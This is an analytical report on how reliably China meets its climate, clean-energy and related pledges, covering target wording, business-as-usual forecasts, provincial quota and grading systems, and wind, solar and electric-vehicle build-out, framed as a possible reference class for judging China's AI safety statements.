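# How reliably China keeps its climate and other non-military pledges, and what that says about its AI safety statements

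## What China has pledged and what counts as keeping a pledge

China's leaders have made public promises to the rest of the world on climate change, foreign aid, trade, endangered wildlife, drug control and other non-military subjects. Most of these are declaratory pledges, meaning commitments that a national leader or government announces in public, usually with no penalty for breaking them. The question is how often China followed them with resource-backed action, meaning money, construction, staff, binding orders or enforcement that serve the pledge.

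China's climate pledges are the easiest to start with because they go back to 2009, most have a number and a date, and outside analysts check them regularly. China also emits more than a third of the world's carbon dioxide, according to *China*, an assessment by Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies. Climate Action Tracker found that in 2024 China passed its 2030 targets for wind and solar capacity and for forests, but that it missed its carbon-intensity target for 2021–25.

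Chinese officials now speak publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) safety, including loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. These statements are too recent to have much of a track record, so one way to judge them is to find a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. It is an open question whether China's climate and trade promises are similar enough to serve as one, and the answer depends partly on what the kept promises have in common.

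### Who makes the promises, and in what form

Few people can commit China to a pledge. President Xi Jinping, who also leads the ruling Communist Party, has announced the main climate targets himself since 2020. In 2009 the premier, Wen Jiabao, did so as head of the State Council, China's cabinet. Ministries handle the filings and write the detailed rules. Raman (2010) reported in *China and India inform UNFCCC on mitigation actions* that Su Wei, a department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, sent Wen's target to the UN in writing.

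Several officials often announce versions of a pledge before it is final. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) traces the latest one to 2023, when China and the United States agreed that their climate plans for 2035 would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, repeated this for China at the 2024 UN climate conference, and Xi did so in April 2025. Xi announced the numerical target that September. China formally filed the plan on 3 November, according to the UNFCCC's record of *China's 2035 National Determined Contributions* (2025).

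That filing is a nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate plan that each country writes for itself and files under the 2015 Paris Agreement. The treaty requires members to file plans but sets no penalty for missing the targets in them. At home, the government turns speeches into policy papers. In October 2021 it issued a "Working Guidance" on carbon peaking and neutrality and an action plan for peaking before 2030, and on 28 October it sent the UN an updated NDC with matching numbers. IGSD, an environmental law institute in Washington, pointed out in *Ahead of COP 26, China Submits Update to NDC* (2021) that none of the targets was new and that only their official standing had changed.

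The five-year plan is China's main planning document, and the National People's Congress, the national legislature, adopts each one. The 14th covers 2021–25 and the 15th covers 2026–30. Officials are responsible for meeting a plan's binding targets, and its other targets are only expected. According to the official magazine Beijing Review, binding targets are mainly government commitments, while "anticipatory" ones, such as economic growth, depend mainly on the market. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the 15th plan shows that both the 17% cut in carbon intensity and the 25% share for non-fossil energy are binding.

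China's five-year plans now contain fewer binding targets. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, counted 33 indicators in the 13th plan (2016–20), almost 60% of them binding, and 21 in the 15th, less than 40% of them binding. The climate targets that are still binding therefore have a status that most of the plan's indicators lack.

Pledges can also become less precise when they move from speeches into plans. The Climate Change Laws of the World database entry *15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the new plan mentions peaking and neutrality without giving a year for either, though the 14th plan gave both years. The 2021 action plan still has the peaking date in its title.

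Statutes and treaties are the firmest form a pledge can take. Wen told the 2009 conference about a Renewable Energy Law and an Energy Conservation Law, but both predated the target he was announcing. The clearest treaty example is from April 2021, when Xi said China would accept the Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to cut a family of refrigerant gases that strongly warm the climate.

### The climate pledges as worded

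China's climate pledges use a few recurring terms. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide a country emits per unit of economic output (GDP). It can fall while total emissions rise. An economy that triples in size while its carbon intensity drops by 40% emits 1.8 times as much as before. Emissions peak in the year they reach their highest level, and nobody can identify that year with confidence until some years later. Carbon neutrality means that forests or machines remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as the country still emits. A gigawatt (GW) measures generating capacity and is roughly the capacity of one large coal-fired unit or nuclear reactor. Wind and solar farms run below full capacity most of the time, so a gigawatt of either produces less electricity than a gigawatt of coal or nuclear can.

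Chinese leaders choose their verbs carefully, and the English versions do not always show it. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), China "intends to achieve" a peak in carbon dioxide emissions around 2030. The plan China filed for the Paris conference seven months later dropped "intends" but kept "around" and "best efforts". In the *Statement by Xi Jinping at the General Debate of the 75th Session* (September 2020), Xi told the UN that China would "aim to" reach the peak before 2030, but the Chinese verb, *lizheng*, is closer to "strive". The English text of his 2021 speech, *Bolstering Confidence and Jointly Overcoming Difficulties To Build a Better World*, uses "strive" for the same goal. In that speech Xi also promised that China would not build new coal-fired power projects abroad, with no softening verb in either language.

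China also attaches conditions to its pledges at some times and not at others. Wen (2009), in *Build Consensus and Strengthen Cooperation To Advance the Historical Process*, said the target would be mandatory in China's own plans and called it a voluntary action with no conditions attached. Six weeks later, Su's letter tied it to an article of the UN climate convention under which developing countries' performance depends on money and technology from rich ones. Xi (2025), in *Full text*, the transcript of his speech to a UN climate summit, said meeting the new targets would take "a supportive and open international environment" as well as China's own efforts.

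The last two sources are speeches by Xi. In *Building on Past Achievements and Launching a New Journey*, Xi (2020) gave the numerical targets for 2030 and said that China "always honors its commitments". In *Remarks by President Xi Jinping at Leaders Summit on Climate*, Xi (2021) added a pledge on coal. The table uses the official English, shortened where the exact wording doesn't matter.

| Date | Who | What China pledged |
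|---|---|---|
| 18 Dec 2009 | Wen, Copenhagen | Cut carbon intensity by 40–45% by 2020 from the 2005 level |
| 28 Jan 2010 | Su's letter, in Raman | "Will endeavour" to do the same; non-fossil energy "around 15%" of the total by 2020; 40 million more hectares of forest and 1.3 billion cubic metres more timber stock than in 2005 |
| 12 Nov 2014 | United States and China | "Intends to achieve" a carbon dioxide peak "around 2030", with "best efforts to peak early"; non-fossil share around 20% by 2030 |
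| 30 June 2015 | Chinese government | Same peak and non-fossil share; carbon intensity down 60–65% by 2030 from 2005; forest stock up about 4.5 billion cubic metres; among the supporting measures, 200 GW of wind and around 100 GW of solar by 2020 |
| 22 Sept 2020 | Xi, UN | "Aim to" peak carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060 |
| 12 Dec 2020 | Xi, climate summit | By 2030: carbon intensity down "over 65 percent" from 2005; non-fossil share around 25%; forest stock up 6 billion cubic metres; over 1,200 GW of wind and solar |
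| 22 Apr 2021 | Xi, leaders' summit | "Strictly control" coal-fired power projects; "strictly limit the increase in coal consumption" in 2021–25 and "phase it down" in 2026–30 |
| 21 Sept 2021 | Xi, UN | "Will not build new coal-fired power projects abroad" |
| 24 Sept 2025 | Xi, UN summit | By 2035: net greenhouse gas emissions 7–10% below peak, "striving to do better"; non-fossil share over 30%; wind and solar over six times the 2020 level, "striving" for 3,600 GW; total forest stock over 24 billion cubic metres |

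The numbers in the pledges are easy to check, but China's leaders left some details undefined. Xi did not set a level for the emissions peak or a base year for the cut that follows, so every extra billion tonnes that China emits at the peak raises what the 2035 pledge allows by 0.90 to 0.93 billion tonnes. The think tank E3G, quoted by Carbon Brief, warned that this could give local authorities a "free pass" to raise emissions until 2030. "Strictly control" has no number attached. In the April 2021 sentence on coal, "it" could refer to coal consumption or only to the increase in it, and on the second reading China would only need to slow the growth. Carbon Brief (2021) noted at the time that Xi had not explained what he meant by "build" in his pledge on coal plants abroad, which left it unclear whether the pledge covered Chinese bank loans to such plants.

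### Three tests

*Was the pledge met as worded?* Suppose a government promises that no shop will sell plastic bags after 2028. If shops stop selling them by then but factories keep making bags and export them all, the government has kept its promise as worded, even if people expected less plastic. A country that promises to "strive" for a target can claim success whatever happens, so the fair course is to treat the number and the date as the promise and the verb as a sign of how confident the speaker was. If a key word can reasonably be read two ways, as "build" can, the verdict has to give both readings.

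*Did resources follow?* Suppose a government promises a poorer neighbour 500 rural clinics within five years. After two years it has budgeted for them, contractors have started work on 150 sites and a training college has enrolled nurses. If the government had produced only a second speech and a logo, an observer could rate the promise lower long before the deadline. This is the only test that can yet be applied to carbon neutrality, which nobody can judge as met or missed until 2060. It also helps in judging sincerity, because it picks up the effort of a government that spends heavily and still misses its target.

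*Would it have happened anyway?* Suppose a city promises to halve its number of landlines in ten years, when the number is already falling by 8% a year. At that rate, 57% of the lines would be gone by the deadline without any policy, so the city would keep its promise without the promise having changed anything. This test is the hardest to apply because it compares the result with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed, and analysts can disagree about the trend.

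Wen told the conference that China's carbon intensity had fallen by 46% between 1990 and 2005. The new target was a further cut of 40–45% over the next fifteen years, or 3.3 to 3.9% a year, slightly below the 4.0% a year that China had already managed. Wen argued that meeting it would take "tremendous efforts", because the country was industrialising quickly and ran on coal. He may have been right, since past rates of improvement don't always continue. But meeting a target close to the existing trend earns less credit than meeting one that goes well beyond it.

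Wang Zhongying, who heads a Chinese government-affiliated energy institute, told Carbon Brief that China's policy targets are a "bottom line" that policymakers are "definitely certain" of meeting. If he is right, a high success rate on the first test partly reflects officials choosing targets they are sure they can meet.

### Promises to build and promises to hold back

China's pledges include promises to build, which add something such as solar capacity, forest or aid, and promises to hold back, which stop or limit something such as coal plants or a chemical. The 1,200 GW and 3,600 GW targets are promises to build. The 2021 coal pledges, the emissions peak and the 2035 emissions cut are promises to hold back.

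When a government promises to build solar farms, manufacturers get orders, provinces get investment and officials get projects to open. When it promises fewer coal plants, particular companies and towns lose income, so they have reason to resist or look for exceptions. An inspector can count turbines, but to confirm that nobody is building a coal plant or making a banned gas, someone has to look everywhere and keep looking. A promise to hold back is also never quite finished, because a country whose emissions have peaked can increase them again the next year, whereas a target for turbines is met once they are built. A promise to keep AI systems under human control would be a promise to hold back.

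Carbon intensity and the non-fossil share of energy are ratios, so a country can meet targets for them without cutting emissions. Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy, 20 of them from non-fossil sources, and pledges to raise that share to 25%. It could burn less coal, which would lower emissions. It could also burn the same amount of coal and add about 6.7 units of wind and solar, making the non-fossil share 26.7 out of 106.7. Either would satisfy the pledge as worded.

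## How Beijing chooses a target and passes it down to officials

Chinese officials tend to announce a climate target only once they expect to reach it. Wang Zhongying's remark that the targets are a "bottom line" suggests this, as does a story from Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford. Allen once asked a Chinese delegate why Beijing had chosen "carbon neutrality" for its 2060 goal when "net zero" and "climate neutrality" were more fashionable terms. The delegate replied, "Because we know what it means." After Xi announced the 2035 targets, Kai Jiang and Allen argued in *When China makes a climate pledge, the world should listen* that Beijing generally promises only what it plans to deliver.

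An anecdote and a remark don't prove much. A better check is to compare a pledge with business as usual, meaning what forecasters expected to happen without it.

### The 2009 pledge and the forecasts

In 2009 Wen promised that China would cut its carbon intensity by 40–45% from the 2005 level by 2020. The official result was a cut of 48.4%, according to a government white paper that China Daily summarised in October 2021. China met the pledge as worded.

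Forecasters disagreed widely about how much of this would have happened without the pledge. Stern and Jotzo (2010), in *How ambitious are China and India's emissions intensity targets?*, used a statistical model of the factors that drive energy use per unit of output. They projected a fall of 24% in that case, according to Stern's blog post *What is Business as Usual for China and India?* (2010). Zhang (2011), in *Assessing China's carbon intensity pledge for 2020*, listed three other forecasts, by the economist Warwick McKibbin and colleagues, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the US Energy Information Administration. The last column of the table shows how far below each forecast China's 2020 emissions would have been with a cut of 40–45%, assuming the same GDP.

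| Forecast | Expected fall in carbon intensity, 2005–20 | Emissions in 2020 if China kept the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Stern and Jotzo | 24% | 21–28% below forecast |
| McKibbin and colleagues | 26% | 19–26% below forecast |
| International Energy Agency | about 40% | 0–8% below forecast |
| US Energy Information Administration | 45% | no lower than forecast |

The gap arose mainly because the forecasters counted different things as existing policy. In its plan for 2006–10, Beijing had ordered a 20% cut in energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP. The IEA assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, so it carried this effort forward to 2020, and the pledge appeared to add little.

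Chandler and Wang (2009) called this a mistake in *Memo to Copenhagen*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The energy-saving policy was due to expire in 2010, Beijing had not yet renewed it, and many provinces had fought to weaken it. It was also harsh, and had closed tens of thousands of factories, power plants and production lines that fell short of efficiency standards. One of the two had supported the policy, so they were not neutral, but their objection is sound, because a forecast that already includes an effort can't show how much difference the effort makes.

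How difficult the pledge looks also depends on which past trend is used. It looks easy against the 1990–2005 figures that Wen cited. But Chandler and Wang pointed out that intensity had turned upwards in 2001 and worsened every year through 2006. Extending that more recent trend would have made the pledge look very demanding.

China's domestic targets are the best evidence that Beijing left itself a margin. According to the white paper, carbon intensity fell 18.8% between 2015 and 2020. Given the 48.4% total fall since 2005, intensity in 2015 was already about 36.5% below its 2005 level. China then needed a further cut of only 6–13% to keep Wen's promise, but its five-year plan required officials to cut 18%.

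The pledge accompanied a serious policy, but Beijing had started that policy three years before Wen spoke. How much the pledge contributed depends on whether Beijing would have kept up the pressure after 2010 without it, which the forecasts cannot show.

Critics said much the same about the 2014 promise to peak emissions around 2030. The Global Energy Institute, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, noted that the IEA's central forecast already had China's emissions peaking shortly after 2030, and that ExxonMobil expected a peak in 2025. The Chamber is a business lobby and not a neutral judge of a climate deal, but the institute was quoting other people's published forecasts.

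### How ambitious the 2035 targets are

China's goal of 3,600 GW of wind and solar by the end of 2035 looks easy to meet. China had passed 1,690 GW by the end of August 2025, according to the State Council Information Office's white paper *Carbon Peaking and Carbon Neutrality* (2025). Adding the remaining 1,910 GW in time requires about 185 GW a year. China added about 360 GW in 2024, so developers could build at about half that speed and still meet the target. The average since 2020, about 240 GW a year, is also well above the required rate.

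Construction may slow, since grids have to absorb the extra power and some new turbines will only replace old ones. Hu Min, who directs a Beijing think tank, told Carbon Brief that market conditions, investment and local policies now matter more to clean energy construction than signals from the central government. If Hu is right, the 3,600 GW figure is more a cautious forecast than an order.

The target for non-fossil energy is closer to the current trend. The white paper shows that the share rose from 16.0% in 2020 to 19.8% in 2024, or 0.95 percentage points a year. To pass 30% by 2035, China has to keep up almost exactly that pace for eleven years. This may be difficult, because whenever total energy use grows, China needs more non-fossil energy just to hold the share steady.

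The promise to cut net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035 is harder to rate because the yearly cut it requires depends on when emissions peak. If they peak in 2030, China must cut them by about 1.4–2.1% a year. If they peaked in 2025, 0.7–1.0% a year would be enough. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group that tracks China's emissions, noted in *Beyond the headline targets* (2026) that the plans for 2026–30 still don't set the year or height of the peak, or a rate of decline afterwards.

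Jiang and Allen wondered how much of the cut would come from methane and how much from carbon dioxide. The plans so far contain little on gases other than carbon dioxide. CREA found that projects targeting these other gases are supposed to reduce emissions by 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2030, about 1% of what China emits of them. The reduction is relative to what each project would otherwise have emitted, so China's total emissions of these gases could still rise.

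### What an easy promise is worth

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, but they also choose which treaties to make. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that, because of this choice, the record cannot show that international agreements need little enforcement. The paper was a reply to a group of political scientists and lawyers who had concluded by the 1990s that the record did show this.

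They illustrated the problem with a school board member who wants to know if cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts few mistakes in either. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces, so she can't tell what the cuts did unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

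Downs and colleagues proposed measuring a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They modelled two countries that start with 100% tariffs and agree to lower them. The deeper the agreed cut, the more each side can gain by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of keeping the deal. A 5% cut holds if cheating is punished with two rounds of retaliation. Under their assumptions, even endless retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. They therefore expected agreements without enforcement to be mostly shallow, and cited the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases, where most of the cutbacks came before countries ratified the treaty.

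No outsider can punish China for missing a climate pledge, so the argument implies that its pledges will stay close to what it would do anyway. The 3,600 GW target fits that prediction. The 2009 pledge fits if judged by the IEA's forecast, but not by Stern and Jotzo's. Downs and colleagues suggested estimating what a country would have done without a treaty from either its situation at signing or the trend before it, though they acknowledged that both methods are crude. Still, if Beijing mostly picks targets within easy reach, a long list of kept pledges is weak evidence of how it would treat a promise that became hard to keep.

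Jiang and Allen don't discuss this argument, but their article contains a reply. They accept that lofty goals have helped by changing ideas of what is possible, and that there is a case for setting very ambitious goals even if they are missed. But they think climate policy now needs plausible plans more than aspirations, and they read China's targets as statements of what the country believes it can deliver.

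A study by Junting Zhong and co-authors uses past data and countries' near-term commitments to build a scenario for global emissions. In the scenario, global carbon dioxide emissions peak this decade and reach net zero around 2070, and warming peaks at just over 2°C. A scenario like this is useful only if governments intend to keep their commitments.

Jiang and Allen are right that a cautious target helps with planning when the government usually meets its targets. But the climate is affected by how much a country actually cuts. A country that promises a 20% cut and achieves 12% has cut more than one that promises 7% and achieves 10%, even though only the second kept its promise. This is why Jiang and Allen put so much weight on Xi's phrase about "striving to do better". Chinese officials can also misjudge what they can achieve, as they did with the carbon-intensity target for 2021–25, which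 China missed.

Downs and colleagues also noted that domestic law can take the place of enforcement from abroad. China has its own version, in which Beijing sets targets for provinces and judges officials by them. However, Beijing runs this system itself and can relax it whenever other goals seem more important.

### From a speech to a provincial quota

Zhang pointed out that an American president's emissions target stays provisional until Congress acts, whereas China's leaders face no such obstacle. After a speech like Xi's in 2020, ministries and provinces start writing the promise into official documents.

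The government calls the documents behind the 2030 and 2060 goals the "1+N" framework. The "1" is the top-level guidance, the Working Guidance and the action plan of October 2021, which set out ten areas of work, including energy, industry, transport and forests. The "N" is everything below them. Ministries wrote plans for whole sectors, for industries such as coal, steel and building materials, and for supporting subjects such as finance, statistics and the training of officials. All 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland also wrote their own.

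According to Carbon Brief, documents called "opinions" give lower levels of government a direction but leave them discretion, while other documents, such as the "measures" that now govern the grading of provinces, are binding.

In March 2026 the National People's Congress adopted the five-year plan for 2026–30. In July the State Council issued an action plan that repeats the five-year plan's binding targets for carbon intensity and non-fossil energy and sets tasks in five areas, as Xinhua's *China issues action plan for carbon peaking during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) reported. Later that month the environment ministry and 18 other national bodies added a climate plan that also covers other greenhouse gases and data systems. CREA noted that these documents came out much earlier in the five-year period than in previous rounds, though some sectoral plans still lack practical targets.

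Under the target responsibility system, Beijing then divides a national target among provinces and judges officials by the result. *China's Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a University of Maryland study, lists the national targets since 2006.

| Five-year plan | Cut in energy intensity | Cut in carbon intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–10 | 20% | none set |
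| 2011–15 | 16% | 17% |
| 2016–20 | 15% | 18% |
| 2021–25 | 13.5% | 18% |
| 2026–30 | replaced by carbon targets | 17% |

Provinces get different targets. For 2016–20, most were given targets to cut carbon intensity by at least 18%, the national figure. Guangxi, Hainan, Gansu, Qinghai and Xinjiang had lower targets, though no province had one below 12%.

Provinces then divide their targets again. The Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's work plan for 2026 splits carbon targets between the city and its districts and introduces carbon budgets. The system also reaches individual companies and institutions. A 2026 notice from the commission and three other city departments covers 930 large energy users, each of which used the equivalent of at least 5,000 tonnes of coal in 2025. Five of them used more than 3 million tonnes each. All 930 must report their energy use every year, and the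 city assesses them against their targets.

### Whether the quotas change what officials do

Li and colleagues compared the results of 30 provinces with their targets for 2016–20, using a research database of energy and emissions instead of the government's own evaluations. They found that 22 provinces met their energy-intensity targets and more than half met their carbon-intensity targets. Nationally, carbon intensity fell by 18.8%, slightly more than the 18% target, but energy intensity fell by 13.2%, short of the 15% target. It is odd that the country missed its energy-intensity target when so many provinces met theirs. The study took its national and provincial figures from different sources, which may explain the mismatch.

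Economic growth had a lot to do with which provinces met their carbon targets. Many of those that missed their targets had slow growth, fast-rising emissions or both. Tianjin and Heilongjiang kept emissions growth fairly low but still missed because their economies grew slowly. Chandler and Wang described the same problem for the whole country in 2009. For China to cut carbon intensity by 4% a year, its emissions could grow half as fast as the economy if GDP grew by 8% a year, but only a third as fast if GDP grew by 6%.

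A province's success is therefore a poor measure of how hard its officials tried. The comparison also can't show what the quotas achieved, because every province had targets in the same years and there was no control group. The clearest signs that quotas change officials' conduct come from cases where the quotas went wrong.

### The power cuts of 2010 and 2021

In December 2009 Chandler and Wang warned that many provinces were unlikely to meet their energy-intensity targets for 2010. Local governments then hurried to catch up. Zhang's paper cites a 2010 collection of news reports by Sina, a Chinese web portal, on a "last-minute rush" that brought "restrictions on production and electricity use across the country".

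Shutting off power is a quick way to improve the ratio. Suppose a province uses 100 units of energy a year to produce 100 units of output, and its steel and cement plants account for 30 units of the energy but only 8 of the output. If officials close those plants for the last three months of the year, the province uses 92.5 units of energy and produces 98 of output, so its energy intensity drops by 5.6%. The improvement disappears when the plants reopen in January, because they are no more efficient than before. The target did change what officials did, but in a way that hurt businesses and did little for the climate.

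The second breakdown came in autumn 2021, a year after Xi announced the carbon neutrality goal. Coal ran short, power stations could not meet demand, and many provinces rationed electricity to factories. Some provinces that were behind on their energy quotas had already told factories to cut back, which made the disruption worse.

Beijing then put supply ahead of limits. It pushed mines to produce more coal, and in the following years officials approved many new coal plants. The 2025 white paper lists "establishing the new before discarding the old" among the principles of China's climate policy. This means that China should have replacements running before it shuts down old energy sources.

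The same priority came up again in 2026, when conflict in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. On 20 April Zheng Shanjie, who heads the National Development and Reform Commission, wrote that China should produce more oil and gas and reinforce coal power as a "base-load guarantee". Two days later the Party leadership and the State Council told officials, in published "opinions", to "strictly control" fossil-fuel consumption. Both messages came from the top, and provincial officials have to work out which matters more when they conflict.

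### From energy quotas to carbon quotas

Another flaw in energy quotas was that they counted solar energy the same as energy from coal. Li and colleagues give the example of Guangxi, in southern China, which missed its energy-intensity target for 2016–20, but got 26% of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2020, compared with 15.9% nationally. Its carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell by 2% while those of most provinces rose. Liaoning, Ningxia, Xinjiang and Hebei did the opposite, meeting their energy targets and missing their carbon ones.

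China is replacing limits on energy with limits on carbon. In 2026–30, the limit on carbon intensity takes priority over the limit on total emissions. Once emissions have peaked, the limit on total emissions will become the main one. By February 2026, 30 provincial governments had written the new system into their proposals for the next five-year plan.

This removes one cause of the earlier power cuts, because a factory that runs on wind power no longer uses up much of its province's quota. A factory that runs on coal still does, and an official who is behind on the target in November could still close it for a month.

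The national limit is loose for now. A 17% cut in carbon intensity over five years leaves emissions unchanged if the economy grows by 3.8% a year. At 5% growth, emissions could be 6% higher in 2030 than in 2025 and China would still hit the target. CREA notes that the current plan sets no cap on total emissions, so limiting them depends on the promise to peak before 2030.

### How Beijing will grade the provinces

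The new carbon quotas come with new rules for judging officials, which the Party and the State Council issued in April 2026. *China establishes assessment system for carbon peaking and carbon neutrality targets*, from Climate Cooperation China, a German-backed programme in Beijing, summarises the rules in English. The details here come from the full Chinese text, which Xinhua released the same month.

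Each province's Party committee and government will receive a yearly grade based on 14 indicators. Five are "control" indicators, which cover the province's total carbon emissions, its progress on carbon intensity, how much coal and oil it uses, and how much of its energy comes from non-fossil sources. The other nine are "supporting" indicators, on subjects such as buildings, transport and forests. A province that passes all 14 is graded "excellent". One that fails only one or two supporting indicators is "qualified", and one that fails any control indicator, or three or more supporting ones, is "unqualified".

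Each province first assesses itself. National ministries then judge the indicators they are responsible for, and the National Development and Reform Commission checks the results with spot visits and outside auditors. The commission proposes a grade after consulting the Party's Organisation Department, which manages officials' careers. The Party leadership and the State Council make the final decision, and a copy of the decision goes to the Party's discipline inspectors.

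A province graded "unqualified" has 30 working days to send the leadership a written plan to fix the problems. If it doesn't follow through, Beijing can summon its leaders for a formal talk. The grades are also an "important reference" in promotion decisions. A province fails automatically if its officials falsify data badly enough to distort the result.

The rules leave room for exceptions. Provinces have to balance carbon cuts against growth and secure energy supplies, and the Commission can adjust its judgement after a natural disaster or other emergency. The Commission's head called for more oil, gas and coal power in April 2026, so the Commission will be grading provinces on limits that can conflict with its own work on energy supply.

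Qin Qi, an analyst at CREA, told Carbon Brief that the "real step forward" is judging each indicator pass or fail, because an overall score could hide a weak result. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute called the rules helpful but expects further political bargaining over how strictly Beijing applies them.

Environmental inspections, in which Beijing sends teams to provinces and agencies, have been more public, and state media often report the findings. In 2021 one team openly criticised the National Energy Administration, the energy regulator, for "falling behind" on low-carbon energy, a criticism that observers at the time called unprecedented. Qin noted that the new grading rules put less emphasis on publishing results than earlier inspections did. The first grades, for 2026, are due in 2027, and people outside the government may not find out which provinces failed.

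## Wind, solar and electric cars: targets met years early

In December 2020 Xi promised that China would have more than 1,200 GW of wind and solar capacity by 2030. China passed that figure in 2024, six years early, according to the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2025* (2025). Capacity was above 1,400 GW by the end of that year, the trade news service Argus Media reported, and 1,673 GW by June 2025. Developers added a record 434 GW in 2025. On 26 October 2026 the National Energy Administration announced that capacity was 2,010 GW at the end of September, according to Xinhua's *China's wind and solar power capacity tops 2 billion kW* (2026). A month later it was 2,040 GW, 70% more than Xi had promised for 2030, according to figures Xinhua published on 25 November.

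Xi's promise was about capacity, which overstates how much wind and solar contribute. At the end of 2025 they made up 47% of China's generating capacity, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. They supplied almost 22% of its electricity that year, according to Climate Action Tracker. Part of the gap is output that goes to waste because grids are crowded.

China has also kept most of its other promises to build clean energy or plant forest, as the table shows.

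| Promise | Year made | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GW of wind and around 100 GW of solar | 2015 | 2020 | About 280 GW and 250 GW in 2020 |
| Around 15% of energy from non-fossil sources | 2010 | 2020 | 16.0% in 2020 |
| Around 20% from non-fossil sources | 2014 | 2030 | About 22% in 2025 |
| Around 25% from non-fossil sources | 2020 | 2030 | About 22% in 2025, so not yet met |
| Over 1,200 GW of wind and solar | 2020 | 2030 | Met in 2024 |
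| Forest stock up 6 billion cubic metres from 2005 | 2020 | 2030 | Met by 2024 |

The 22% figure comes from Myllyvirta (2026), *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*. To reach 25% by 2030, China needs to gain about 0.6 percentage points a year, less than the 0.95 points a year it gained between 2020 and 2024. Climate Action Tracker expects China to get there without new policy. But emissions could still rise. Myllyvirta calculates that if energy demand keeps growing as it did in 2025 and the share rises only to 25%, China's use of fossil fuels would grow by 3% a year.

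The forest target measures the volume of timber in living trees. After passing it, China raised the promised increase from 6 billion cubic metres to 11 billion by 2035. Climate Action Tracker credits the growth to planting programmes such as the Three-North Shelterbelt, a band of trees across northern China. That programme began in 1978, decades before any Chinese leader made a climate pledge, so the growth can be only partly due to the pledge.

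### Electric cars

Chinese statistics count battery cars, plug-in hybrids (which also have a petrol engine) and a few fuel-cell vehicles as "new energy vehicles". In September 2025 Xi promised that these vehicles would be the mainstream of new vehicle sales by 2035, but they already made up more than half of new passenger car sales that year. China's earlier domestic targets were also cautious. In November 2020 the government aimed for about 20% of new car sales by 2025, and its 2021 action plan for carbon peaking aimed for about 40% of new vehicles by 2030. The share reached 41% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth* (2026).

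The share was higher still in October 2026, when these vehicles made up 64.3% of all the vehicles that manufacturers in China sold, including exports, according to Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026). China National Radio's website reported a record share of 67.5% among passenger cars sold to buyers in China.

That record came in a shrinking market. Chinese buyers bought 13.7% fewer new energy vehicles than a year earlier, while sales of other cars, mostly petrol ones, fell by 45% as oil prices rose, according to the news site ifeng. Manufacturers still sold about 13% more new energy vehicles in total, but only because exports rose by about 140%.

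Most cars on the road still burn only petrol or diesel. Electric and plug-in vehicles made up about 12% of the total at the end of 2025, up from less than 2% five years earlier.

### What drove the construction

For years China supported wind and solar mainly through feed-in tariffs, which were government-set prices that grid companies had to pay for each unit of power. It introduced a national tariff for onshore wind in 2009 and one for solar in 2011. Both were higher than the price of coal power, and a surcharge on electricity bills paid for the difference. Because developers knew the price for years ahead, they could estimate a project's income, and banks could lend against it. As equipment became cheaper, the government lowered the tariffs. In 2021 it stopped subsidising most new projects but still guaranteed them a price close to that of coal power.

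That guarantee ended for new projects in June 2025. They now compete for contracts that fix a "strike price" for part of their output. If a solar farm's strike price is 0.30 yuan per unit and the market pays 0.20 yuan, the farm receives a top-up of 0.10 yuan. If the market pays 0.35 yuan, it gives back 0.05 yuan. The farm sells the rest of its power at the market price, which can be very low at midday, when every solar farm is producing. Tao Ye of a government renewable energy centre told a conference that the midday price for solar power in the northern province of Shanxi is only 32% of the benchmark price for coal power, Yicai reported.

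Wind and solar farms have no fuel to buy, so most of their cost comes before they sell any power. This makes cheap loans especially valuable to developers. State-owned companies with government-backed finance have traditionally dominated energy investment in China, according to the IEA. Borrowing also became cheaper in general, as the interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell by 1.18 percentage points between 2020 and 2025.

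The table gives Carbon Brief's figures, which CREA compiled, for spending by companies and governments. Amounts are in trillions of yuan; 7.2 trillion yuan is about $1 trillion.

| Investment | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean energy | 4.11 | 6.00 | 6.28 | 7.20 |
| Electric vehicle factories | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Solar farms | 0.34 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| Onshore wind farms | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
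| Solar equipment factories | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The total depends on what is included. Carbon Brief counts railways and factories, while the IEA uses a narrower definition and estimated $627 billion for 2025. CREA's more cautious method gives only $430 billion for the same sectors. On any of these counts, China spent much more on clean energy than on fossil fuels, which received about $260 billion. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) forecast that clean energy investment in China would grow by another 7% in 2026.

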